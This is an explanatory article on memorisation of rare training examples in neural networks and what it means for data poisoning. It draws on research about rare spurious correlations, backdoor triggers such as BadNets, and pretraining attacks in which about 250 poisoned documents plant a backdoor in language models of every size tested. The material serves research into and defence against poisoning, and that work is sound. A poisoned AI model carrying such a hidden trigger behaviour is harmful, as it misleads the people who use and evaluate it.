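# How neural networks respond to rare training data, and what this means for data poisoning

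## Rare training data and data poisoning: the basic ideas

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of what it learns comes from recurring patterns in its training data, but a pattern that occurs only once can also affect what it learns. In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) trained a network to recognise faces. One of its training photographs of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, had a distinctive pink background. They then mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the network's answer "Tony Blair", and found that it was his face in three test photographs but the pink background in the training photograph.

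Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, go further, saying that the network learned from this one photograph to favour the name "Tony Blair" for all pictures with pink backgrounds. The pictures that Leino and Fredrikson published support a weaker claim, because they show the pink background influencing the network only on the photograph it had trained on. Yang and colleagues then tested the stronger claim by adding an artificial pattern to a few training pictures of one class. One to three such pictures, among 50,000 or more, could be enough for the pattern to push the network towards that class on new pictures.

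This kind of link between an irrelevant pattern and a label, when it appears in only a few training examples, is called a rare spurious correlation. It can arise by accident, as it did with the pink background. Someone can also add it deliberately, which is one form of data poisoning.

### How a network learns

A neural network has adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn an input such as a picture into an output such as a probability for each possible name. Training sets these numbers using a loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Most training aims to find the parameters that make the sum of the losses over all training examples as small as possible, as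 Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis explain in *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation.

The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The training program moves each parameter a small step the opposite way, normally after looking at a small batch of examples, and repeats this many thousands of times:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

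A single photograph among 60,000 can affect training even though each example adds only one term to the sum. An example that the model already predicts well has a loss close to zero and contributes almost no gradient, while one that it predicts badly keeps contributing.

Language models learn in the same way from text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers then turn the model into an assistant or an agent by fine-tuning it on smaller sets of example conversations and using reinforcement learning, in which better answers earn higher scores.

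Larger models are usually pretrained on more text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and a corpus of that size is called compute-optimal. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed this rule in the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, so their 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which is more text than anyone could check by reading.

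### Long-tailed data

Training data rarely cover their subjects evenly, and word counts are the standard example. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf ranked words from most to least frequent and found that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, gives the rule as frequency = C / rank, where C is a constant that depends on the text. In a sample of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the words and "of", the second most frequent word, slightly over 3.5%.

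The table applies the rule to an idealised collection with 100,000 different items, in which the commonest appears a million times.

| Rank of the item | Number of appearances | Share of all appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000,000 | 8.3% |
| 100th | 10,000 | 0.083% |
| 10,000th | 100 | 0.00083% |

In this collection, the 100 most common items account for about 43% of all appearances. The 90,000 items ranked below 10,000th appear fewer than 100 times each, but together they account for about 19%. They are the long tail, the patterns that are each rare but together make up a sizeable part of the data. In real text, frequency can fall even faster among very rare words. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes a second, steeper slope there, where moving ten times further down the ranking cuts the frequency by more than a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The bottom row of the table may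 therefore overstate how often the rarest items appear.

The same skewed distribution appears outside vocabulary. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, counted how often people opened the English Wikipedia pages of about 40,900 rivers in 2024. They found that 81 rivers, 0.2% of the total, drew a third of the views. Views of car models were less concentrated, with 267 models (3.6%) drawing a third. Page views measure readers' interest and are only a proxy for how often a river or car model appears in a training set. The researchers also found that different measures of popularity can disagree, so these figures only roughly indicate the shape of the distribution.

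*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several kinds of material in the tail of a language model's data, including rare entities, niche expertise, languages with little text online, and historical or cultural facts with a small digital presence. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish between classes that are rare as a whole, valid but unusual examples of common classes, and noise, such as a picture with the wrong label. They argue that current research too often treats unusual examples and noise as the same thing. However, Usynin and colleagues note that, during training, a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare group. The distinction matters for security because an attacker's documents are also in the tail.

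### Fitting, spread and persistence

"Sensitivity to rare data" can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them separately:

- Does the model fit the rare example, so that it gives the trained answer for that very example?
- Does the effect spread to other inputs?
- Does the effect last when training continues on other data?

Fitting is the least demanding of these. Usynin and colleagues point to experiments in which networks fitted large datasets with random labels, where there was no pattern to find. Researchers test for memorisation by comparing models trained with and without the example, and for spread by making the same comparison on a different input. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, observe that many papers use "memorisation" to mean learning or fitting. Persistence falls under forgetting, which they treat as a separate phenomenon closely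 connected to memorisation.

The pink background example shows why the distinction matters. Leino and Fredrikson's pictures are evidence of fitting, while Yang and colleagues make a claim about spread. We can't tell from either whether the effect would have survived another month of training on other faces.

A language model can store a fact from its training data but fail to recall it when the question is put differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer, then asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They checked whether the model knew the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. For example, the rock band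 Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet without reasoning before answering, such models could not recall 25–33% of them. Reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. Some of the gap between storage and direct recall comes from the definitions, because a single success in either completion task counted as storage, while knowledge required success on all four questions. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia as a source, so the facts were probably not the rarest in a model's training data. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat a wrong answer as proof that training had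 no effect.

Souly and colleagues planted a behaviour in a partly trained language model, then continued training it on clean text. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poison into the data. They had too few cases to explain the difference.

### What data poisoning is

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. It is separate from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

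Those early attacks aimed at general damage, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The attacker makes the model worse on everything until it is no longer worth using. The damage tends to be noticeable because ordinary measures of accuracy fall sharply.

A targeted attack changes a model's answers on a small number of chosen inputs without affecting its general performance. The target might be one photograph or a subpopulation, meaning a group of similar examples. NIST reports that attacking a subpopulation takes a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the size of the group. Testing average accuracy does little to detect targeted attacks because they affect too few cases to change the average noticeably.

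An attacker may want a language model to repeat a false fact. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists false claims and compliance with harmful requests among the behaviours that poisoned training data can induce. Like a targeted error, a false fact concerns one subject. But people can ask about that subject in many ways, so the attack is of little use unless it works across different wordings.

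A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The first backdoor for image classifiers, BadNets in 2017, used a small patch in the corner of some training pictures as its trigger. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, and the behaviour can be anything from producing nonsense to giving an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Because the attacker wants the model to behave normally the rest of the time, a developer who does not know the trigger may run every standard evaluation and see nothing wrong. A backdoor takes more work than poisoning without a trigger, because the attacker must both poison the training data and later get the trigger into the input.

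The division into general, targeted and backdoor attacks is common, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, uses it too. Attacks that teach a model false facts fit less neatly, because the division was developed around classifiers, which output labels rather than statements about the world.

How an attacker can poison training data depends on the stage of training. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, which anyone can add to. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is.

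### Poison count and poison share

There are two ways to measure how much poison a training set contains. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The poison share is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned, measured in examples or in tokens.

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average. The arithmetic for 250 of them in the training set of the 13-billion-parameter model is:

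250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or about 0.00016%

The same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the researchers used to train a model with 600 million parameters. That share is more than twenty times larger than the previous one.

The risk depends heavily on whether an attack's success is determined by the share of poisoned documents in the training data or by their number. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as the 0.1% in a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. With documents of the length above, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one. If success depends on the share, bigger models are safer because the attacker's work grows with the training set. If a fixed number is enough, adding clean text doesn't increase the attacker's work,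 and a larger web crawl gives the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

A source's share of the training data also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining corpus. Its share of the tokens could be higher or lower, depending on how long its articles are compared with other web pages.

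### Why rare facts and rare poison seem to disagree

Language models are unreliable on rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that they seldom err on facts that many documents mention, such as Einstein's birthday. For arbitrary facts, which follow from no general pattern, the paper derives a lower limit on a model's errors from the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored unpopular facts nearly as often as popular ones, but that the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in every size of model they pretrained, even though the results on rare facts suggest that a small number of documents should have little effect.

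The comparison is not quite equal, because the fact appears once while the poisoned documents repeat a single lesson 250 times. The tests also differ. Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if it can answer without the original passage, whereas a backdoor works if the model responds to the same trigger used in training. The attacker's task therefore looks closer to storage than to recall. But these differences do not explain everything. The backdoor also worked when the trigger followed text that the models had not trained on, so its effect had spread beyond the poisoned documents. In Yang and colleagues' image experiments, as few as one to three examples were enough to produce this kind of spread.

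## Why fitting one-off examples lowers error

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that fitting one-off examples lowers error on long-tailed data, because some of them represent groups that will come up again. He points out that modern networks typically get 95–100% of their training labels right, often while getting only 50–80% of test labels right, so they must be fitting many labels that they could not have worked out from the other examples. The textbook name for fitting a single odd photograph is overfitting, where a model matches accidents of its training data and so does worse on new data. Developers try to prevent it with regularisation, meaning any technique that restricts or penalises complicated models.

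### The long-tail theory

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, such as close-up photographs of one species of bird. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. A subpopulation's frequency is the probability that a random example comes from it, and the training algorithm does not have access to these frequencies. Feldman's model assigns each subpopulation a frequency drawn at random from a long-tailed list of values, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1.

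In a training set of n examples, a subpopulation whose frequency is far above 1/n will appear many times, one far below 1/n will probably not appear at all, and one near 1/n may appear once. A training example that is the only one from its subpopulation is called a singleton.

The theory assumes that the learner cannot reliably predict a subpopulation's label without an example from it. It also assumes that the label learned from one example carries over to other members of the same subpopulation. Feldman calls this second assumption coupling. Without it, fitting a photograph would barely lower error, because the identical photograph will almost never appear again. Feldman shows that coupling holds for some methods that copy the label of the most similar training example and, under certain conditions, for linear classifiers. He does not show it for deep networks, but argues that it is likely.

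With perfect coupling, the main result for singletons is:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of unfitted singletons

An unfitted singleton is one that the trained model labels wrongly. The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible algorithm, which still makes mistakes on subpopulations missing from the training set. The quantity τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once:

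τ₁ = E[α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a subpopulation's frequency and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A subpopulation with frequency α has a probability of n × α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once. The formula therefore averages the frequencies, giving more weight to those likely to produce one-off examples. If coupling is weaker, not fitting these examples adds proportionally less error.

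Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting one-off examples, using 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of about 15%.

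### A worked example

A simpler case shows where such numbers come from. Take 10,000 training examples and 2,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/10,000. The rare subpopulations make up 20% of the data, and common ones make up the rest. The expected number of rare subpopulations that appear exactly once is:

2,000 × 10,000 × (1/10,000) × (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 736

About another 736 never appear, and every learner has to guess their labels. The remaining 528 or so appear at least twice. A learner that refuses to fit singletons can lose up to:

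736 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points of accuracy

That is the loss if the learner gets all 736 subpopulations wrong. If it guesses among ten equally likely labels, it will be right a tenth of the time and lose about 6.6 points.

We can now replace some of the common data with 10 million outliers, which are subpopulations so rare that they will hardly ever come up again. Each has a frequency of one in 100 million.

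| | Useful rare subpopulations | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 2,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share of all data | 20% | 10% |
| Expected singletons in the training set | 736 | 1,000 |
| Most accuracy lost by ignoring those singletons | 7.4 points | 0.001 points |

The learner cannot separate the 1,000 outliers from the useful singletons by counting appearances, because each has appeared once. If it could identify the outliers, it could ignore them all with almost no increase in error. About 42% of the 1,736 singletons are useful, so τ₁ drops from 1/10,000 to about 0.42/10,000. Fitting only a random half of the singletons would raise error by up to 3.7 points. To get the full benefit, the learner has to fit all 1,736, including the 1,000 nearly worthless outliers.

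This argument depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n, not just on the training set containing many one-off examples. If the outliers were the only rare subpopulations, the training set would still contain 1,000 one-off examples, but ignoring them would raise error by only a thousandth of a point. Feldman proves more generally that ignoring one-off examples has a negligible effect on error when there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/n.

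Fitting one-off examples can lower error even when some are mislabelled. When a subpopulation has only one example, the learner has little to check its label against, so fitting the given label is the best policy if that label is still the most likely one. The added error from not fitting is then multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If errors replaced a fifth of the labels with random ones, the margin would be at least 0.8, and not fitting singletons in the example above could still add about 5.9 points of error.

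However, fitting a wrong label in a well-covered subpopulation can do harm, because many correct labels contradict it. Li and colleagues add that memorising errors may reduce performance if the noise rate is high.

### Measuring memorisation and influence

To test the theory, researchers need to know which labels a network has memorised. Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as:

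probability that the model labels the example correctly when trained with it − the same probability when trained without it

A training example's memorisation score is the probability that a network labels it correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. If a network labels a photograph correctly in 90% of training runs that include it and in 20% of those that don't, the photograph's score is 0.7. The average score over the whole training set is expected to equal the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, so a network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.24.

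Influence uses the same comparison for a different input:

probability that the model labels a test input correctly when trained with the example − the same probability when trained without it

Memorisation is an example's influence on itself, which Usynin and colleagues call "self-influence". They stress that not all memorised examples significantly influence a test input.

Measuring these quantities directly would mean removing one example at a time and retraining repeatedly. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) say this would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, so they used random subsets instead. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. Any given photograph was in the training set of about 1,400 models and missing from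 about 600. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the photograph's memorisation score and of its influence on every test photograph, all from the same 2,000 models. This method still takes a lot of computation, but Ren, Luo and Li (2026) found in *APEX* that a test requiring much less computation, on a single trained network, correlates strongly with these memorisation scores.

About 32% of the ImageNet photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring ones were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of photographs at random.

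The gap of 0.8 points is small for a set of roughly 410,000 photographs. One reason is that removing a random 32% of the training set also removes about 32% of the memorised examples. Another is that the memorised set includes mislabelled pictures, whose removal should do little or no harm. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that memorised examples are mostly junk, since removing junk should do less damage than removing random photographs. The result doesn't prove that memorisation itself helped, because removing a photograph takes away everything the network could learn from it, including anything about common patterns.

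Feldman and Zhang give more direct evidence by searching ImageNet for pairs of photographs of the same class, one from the training set and one from the test set. The training photograph had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raise accuracy on the test photograph by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test photographs. For 1,298 of those test photographs, or 2.6% of the test set, only one training photograph raised accuracy by that much. Models might still have labelled many of them correctly some of the time without that training photograph.

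"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) identified 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Each pair matched a memorised training picture with a test picture it helped the model classify. Removing the training pictures in those pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The memorised pictures had therefore helped with a small number of similar pictures and made little difference elsewhere. The theory assumes this narrow effect, but some poisoned examples affect a much wider range of inputs.

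Some of the benefit, but not all of it, comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs of training and test pictures with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and memorising a near-copy of a test picture helps a model classify it. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

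These experiments also cover only images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was, by its own account, the first to test the theory on language tasks.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each picture, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation must therefore have happened before the final layer. A developer who retrains only the last layer on clean data may leave what the network memorised from a rare example largely intact, although this experiment did not test that.

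### Storing irrelevant details

Remembering a label takes very little information. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) show that a learner may also have to store most of the example itself, including details irrelevant to the task (*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*).

In one classification problem, every example is a long string of zeros and ones. Each subpopulation has fixed values at a few positions and random values at the rest, and the task is to identify which subpopulation a new string belongs to. If the learner has several strings from one subpopulation, it can compare them and discard the positions that vary. If it has only one, it cannot distinguish the fixed positions from the random ones. A new string from the same subpopulation will match the earlier one at all the fixed positions and about half of the others, so to classify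 the new string reliably, the learner has to keep information about the whole earlier string.

Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy on such problems must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the entire dataset, much of it irrelevant to the task. The result applies to every training algorithm and model type, so a better design cannot remove the need to store this information. Collecting more data can, because with enough examples there are no singletons left.

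They also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data of this kind, then tried to reconstruct the singletons using only the models' answers to queries. On average, they recovered over 97% of each singleton's bits.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information that the learner cannot separate. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) concludes that storing training data is necessary in certain problems with long strings of bits and a single relevant example. Li and colleagues say it is unclear how far results like these apply to more typical datasets.

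The need to store details of singletons only partly explains why the network in Leino and Fredrikson's face-recognition experiment used a pink background to identify Tony Blair. A single photograph doesn't show that the face matters and the background does not. But the network was also trained on other photographs of Blair, and it still used the background, so rare spurious correlations must have other causes too.

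### Can regularised networks do without it?

Regularisation can make networks worse at fitting random labels while hardly reducing their accuracy on real test data. Arpit and colleagues found this in a 2017 experiment and took it as evidence that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman disagrees, because nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% test accuracy, so they had memorised a great deal. With the two techniques that left training accuracy slightly lower, at about 97%, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

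Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image a random extra label and added an output layer to predict it. Since nothing in the image determines this label, the layer can succeed only if the network's internal representation retains details that identify individual images. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. The researchers then penalised the network for retaining such details.

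The penalty's effect depended on the data. On the full ImageNet, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and did not help on small subsets of ImageNet. It helped substantially when the researchers deliberately added wrong labels. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the penalty left the network unable to correctly predict the classes with few training images. This pattern fits the theory well, because suppressing memorisation helps where examples are plentiful or noisy and hurts where they are scarce.

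The gain on full ImageNet is also weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, because the penalty applied only to the network's final layer, and image-specific information increased in several earlier layers. Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation throughout the network by penalising every layer, but test accuracy did not improve.

The objection also assumes that fitting noise is harmful, but that depends on the network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled pictures and 1,400 pictures of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small or shallow networks were most accurate on new pictures of cats and dogs if training stopped before they had fitted the car labels. Larger, deeper networks were most accurate after fitting every random label, and lost little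 accuracy if training continued.

They also proved that this can happen in a simpler setting, kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The result depends on the balance between the part of the model that learns the general rule and the part that fits individual labels. At one balance, fitting everything gives a lower error than stopping at any earlier point. Why large networks behave similarly remains an open question. The random car labels could not have helped with cats and dogs, so the experiment shows only that fitting noise can be harmless, which is a weaker claim than Feldman's.

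Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that memorisation can still do harm in combination with a spurious correlation. Suppose most cows in a training set stand on grass. A network could learn to recognise grass and memorise the few pictures of cows on beaches. Its training loss would then be close to zero, so further training would not push it to learn what a cow looks like, and it would do badly on new pictures of cows on beaches.

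### Combining rare features

In the cases so far, a memorised example has helped only with inputs that resemble it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026) shows that it can also help with new combinations. The paper begins with a linear model, in which every feature of an input adds a fixed amount to the output. Common features appear in many training examples, so training can determine their contributions accurately. Most examples contain at most one rare feature, whose contribution is the label minus the contributions of the common features. If an example's label is 8 and its common features account for 5, the rare feature must contribute 3.

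A model that has learned two rare features in this way can handle an input containing both, even if they never appeared together in training. However, it is also sensitive to label errors. If the label should have been 7 but was recorded as 8, the model will estimate the rare feature's contribution as 3 instead of 2, and there is no second example to correct it. For new inputs that combine t rare features, each seen once in training, the expected squared error is roughly t times the variance of the label noise.

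Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on adding up three handwritten digits. They inserted characters from other alphabets into the training data, each appearing only once. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Performance was much worse with strong regularisation, or when networks processed the three images as a single picture. Good performance on this task therefore required both memorisation and a design that let the network combine what it had memorised.

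### Useful and planted singletons

The same argument applies to an example that an attacker has planted. In the worked example, suppose the attacker picks one of the 736 rare subpopulations missing from the training set and adds a single mislabelled example from it. The learner now has 1,737 singletons. Like the others, the planted one appears only once, and no correctly labelled example from its subpopulation contradicts it. If the learner fits it and coupling holds, the model will mislabel the whole subpopulation.

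The attack lowers accuracy by about 0.01 points, since the subpopulation makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. Refusing to fit any singletons would block the attack but could lower accuracy by 7.4 points, so developers who choose training methods for their accuracy will tend to choose ones that also fit the planted example. Feldman and Zhang suggest that deep learning memorises so readily because developers, by selecting for accuracy, have in effect tuned their methods for long-tailed data with few errors.

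An attacker who targets a common subpopulation has to overcome the correct examples of it already in the training data, which fits NIST's observation that larger groups require more poisoned examples.

Under the theory, a defender cannot tell useful singletons from planted ones by rarity alone, but may have other information, such as who supplied an example or whether its content looks suspicious. The defender can also limit how much any one example changes the model's predictions, but Feldman shows that this limits memorisation too, and so reduces accuracy on legitimate examples from the long tail.

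## How a handful of examples teaches a general rule

In the long-tail theory, memorised examples mainly affect inputs that resemble them as a whole. A rare spurious correlation can affect a much wider range of inputs, because one part of an example, such as a pink background, can appear in pictures that otherwise have nothing in common with it.

### Marking a few training pictures

Yang and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to learn such a link. They used three standard datasets of small pictures, each with ten classes. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing) have 60,000 training pictures each, and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) has 50,000. In each dataset they picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to some of that class's training pictures. The number of marked pictures ranged from 1 to 5,000 (1 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10). They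 left the labels unchanged, so a marked zero was still labelled "zero".

After training, they ran the network on each test picture with and without the pattern and compared the probabilities of the target class. Their measure is the spurious score:

spurious score = share of test pictures for which P(target class, with pattern) − P(target class, without pattern) > ε

The threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 here, or 10 percentage points. Suppose a network gives a picture of a seven a 2% probability of being a zero, and adding the pattern raises this to 15%. The rise of 13 percentage points is above the threshold, so the picture counts towards the score even if the network still classifies it as a seven.

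The strongest pattern was random noise covering the whole picture. Three marked pictures were enough to raise the pattern's score significantly in all three datasets, for both reported target classes, and in some cases one was enough. Three pictures are 0.005% of the MNIST training set.

Changing the network's answers took more marked pictures. The researchers added the pattern to every test picture outside the target class and measured accuracy on those pictures. Strong noise lowered accuracy even in networks trained without marked pictures, so only an additional fall is evidence of a learned link. That additional fall became noticeable at around 10 to 100 marked training pictures, or 0.017% to 0.17% of a training set of 60,000 and 0.02% to 0.2% of CIFAR-10. (The paper's own percentages, 0.001% to 0.01%, are too low for these counts.)

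Yang and colleagues also tested natural backgrounds, using photographs labelled with both an object and a context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. They removed every training photograph with a given context, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. If the only autumn scenes in training show aeroplanes, the network may label a bear in an autumn scene as an aeroplane. Ten such photographs, roughly 0.02–0.03% of the training set, significantly increased these errors in five of nine trials. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. With grass or dim light as the context, 100 photographs significantly increased the errors in every trial.

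The natural-image test made the link between autumn scenes and aeroplanes easier to learn in one respect, because the test removed every counterexample. An ordinary photograph collection would probably include some autumn scenes without aeroplanes.

### Why some patterns need fewer examples

Networks learned noise spread over the whole picture more easily than small marks. The noise also changed the pictures more, so its spread may not be the reason it was easier to learn. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the pixel values of the original and altered pictures was 7.7 to 23.2 for the noise patterns and 0.8 to 4.3 for the small marks. Across all the patterns, this distance correlated with the average spurious score at 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset.

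The type of network also mattered. Simple, fully connected networks learned the most visible of the small marks from fewer than 100 pictures, while the deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 barely learned it. Among the deeper networks, the marked pictures affected VGG16 slightly less than ResNet20, even though VGG16 has about 500 times as many parameters. The finding that one to three pictures can be enough therefore applies to strong patterns, not to every mark on every network.

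Yang and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the effect rises so steeply. The model has two classes, with correct outputs of +1 and −1. Each input has a true feature, which separates the classes imperfectly, and a separate part where the pattern can appear. Training finds the weights that minimise the average squared error. When few examples carry the pattern, the equations in their proof reduce to:

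effect of the pattern on the output ≈ u × pR / (1 + pR)

Here p is the share of the training set that carries the pattern. R is the squared strength of the pattern divided by the variance of the inputs in the pattern's direction, so it is large when the pattern stands out from ordinary variation. The quantity u is how far the average output for the target class falls short of +1 when the model uses only the true feature. If the average output is 0.8, then u is 0.2, and the pattern can add at most about 0.2. (The paper's own approximation has the pattern's strength in one place where its equations give the strength of the true feature.)

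The table shows the effect as a percentage of u for two illustrative values of R.

| Marked examples out of 60,000 | Effect if R = 100 | Effect if R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 100 | 14% | 94% |

The effect reaches half its maximum when p = 1/R. If R is 10,000, that is only six examples out of 60,000. Yang and colleagues call the steep rise near zero a phase transition.

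In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) report a result that fits this account. They trained networks on artificial data in which two coordinates determined the class and a third was zero in every example except one. By their test, 82.6% of 500 networks learned to respond to the third coordinate. When they added random noise to that coordinate in the training data, the figure fell to 41.4%. In the linear model, this kind of noise lowers R.

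The linear model fits the small marks less well. Yang and colleagues represent these marks by setting the variance in the pattern's direction to zero, as if the corner of every unmarked picture were blank. This makes R infinite, so the model predicts the full effect from any nonzero share of marked pictures, however faint the mark. But in the experiments, faint marks were harder to learn, possibly because a real network trains for a limited number of steps, which may be too few for a weak pattern to gain much weight.

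Yang and colleagues do not claim that their analysis carries over to neural networks, and later work gives reasons for caution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) found that two-layer networks kept significant spurious correlations with almost no regularisation, unlike its result for linear regression. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses nonlinear networks directly, but covers only common shortcuts.

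### A feature that appears once

Hartley and colleagues also tested image datasets in which only one training picture contained a particular feature. The feature was a small letter "A" or, for chest X-rays, a made-up patient's name. They measured how much adding it to other pictures with the same label raised the probability of that label:

M = average of [P(label, with feature) − P(label, without feature)]

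They counted a network as having memorised the feature if the rise was statistically significant.

| Dataset | Networks trained | Share counted as memorising | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| CelebA (faces) | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

Most of these effects are small. On the X-rays, the name raised the probability by an average of 0.7 percentage points. With enough pictures, a significance test can detect even a tiny rise, and adding any letter may shift a network's output slightly up or down. The test compared pictures with and without the feature, but did not compare the network with one trained without the marked picture, so some of the networks in the table may have learned nothing from that picture. Yang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because their experiments included networks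 trained on unmarked data.

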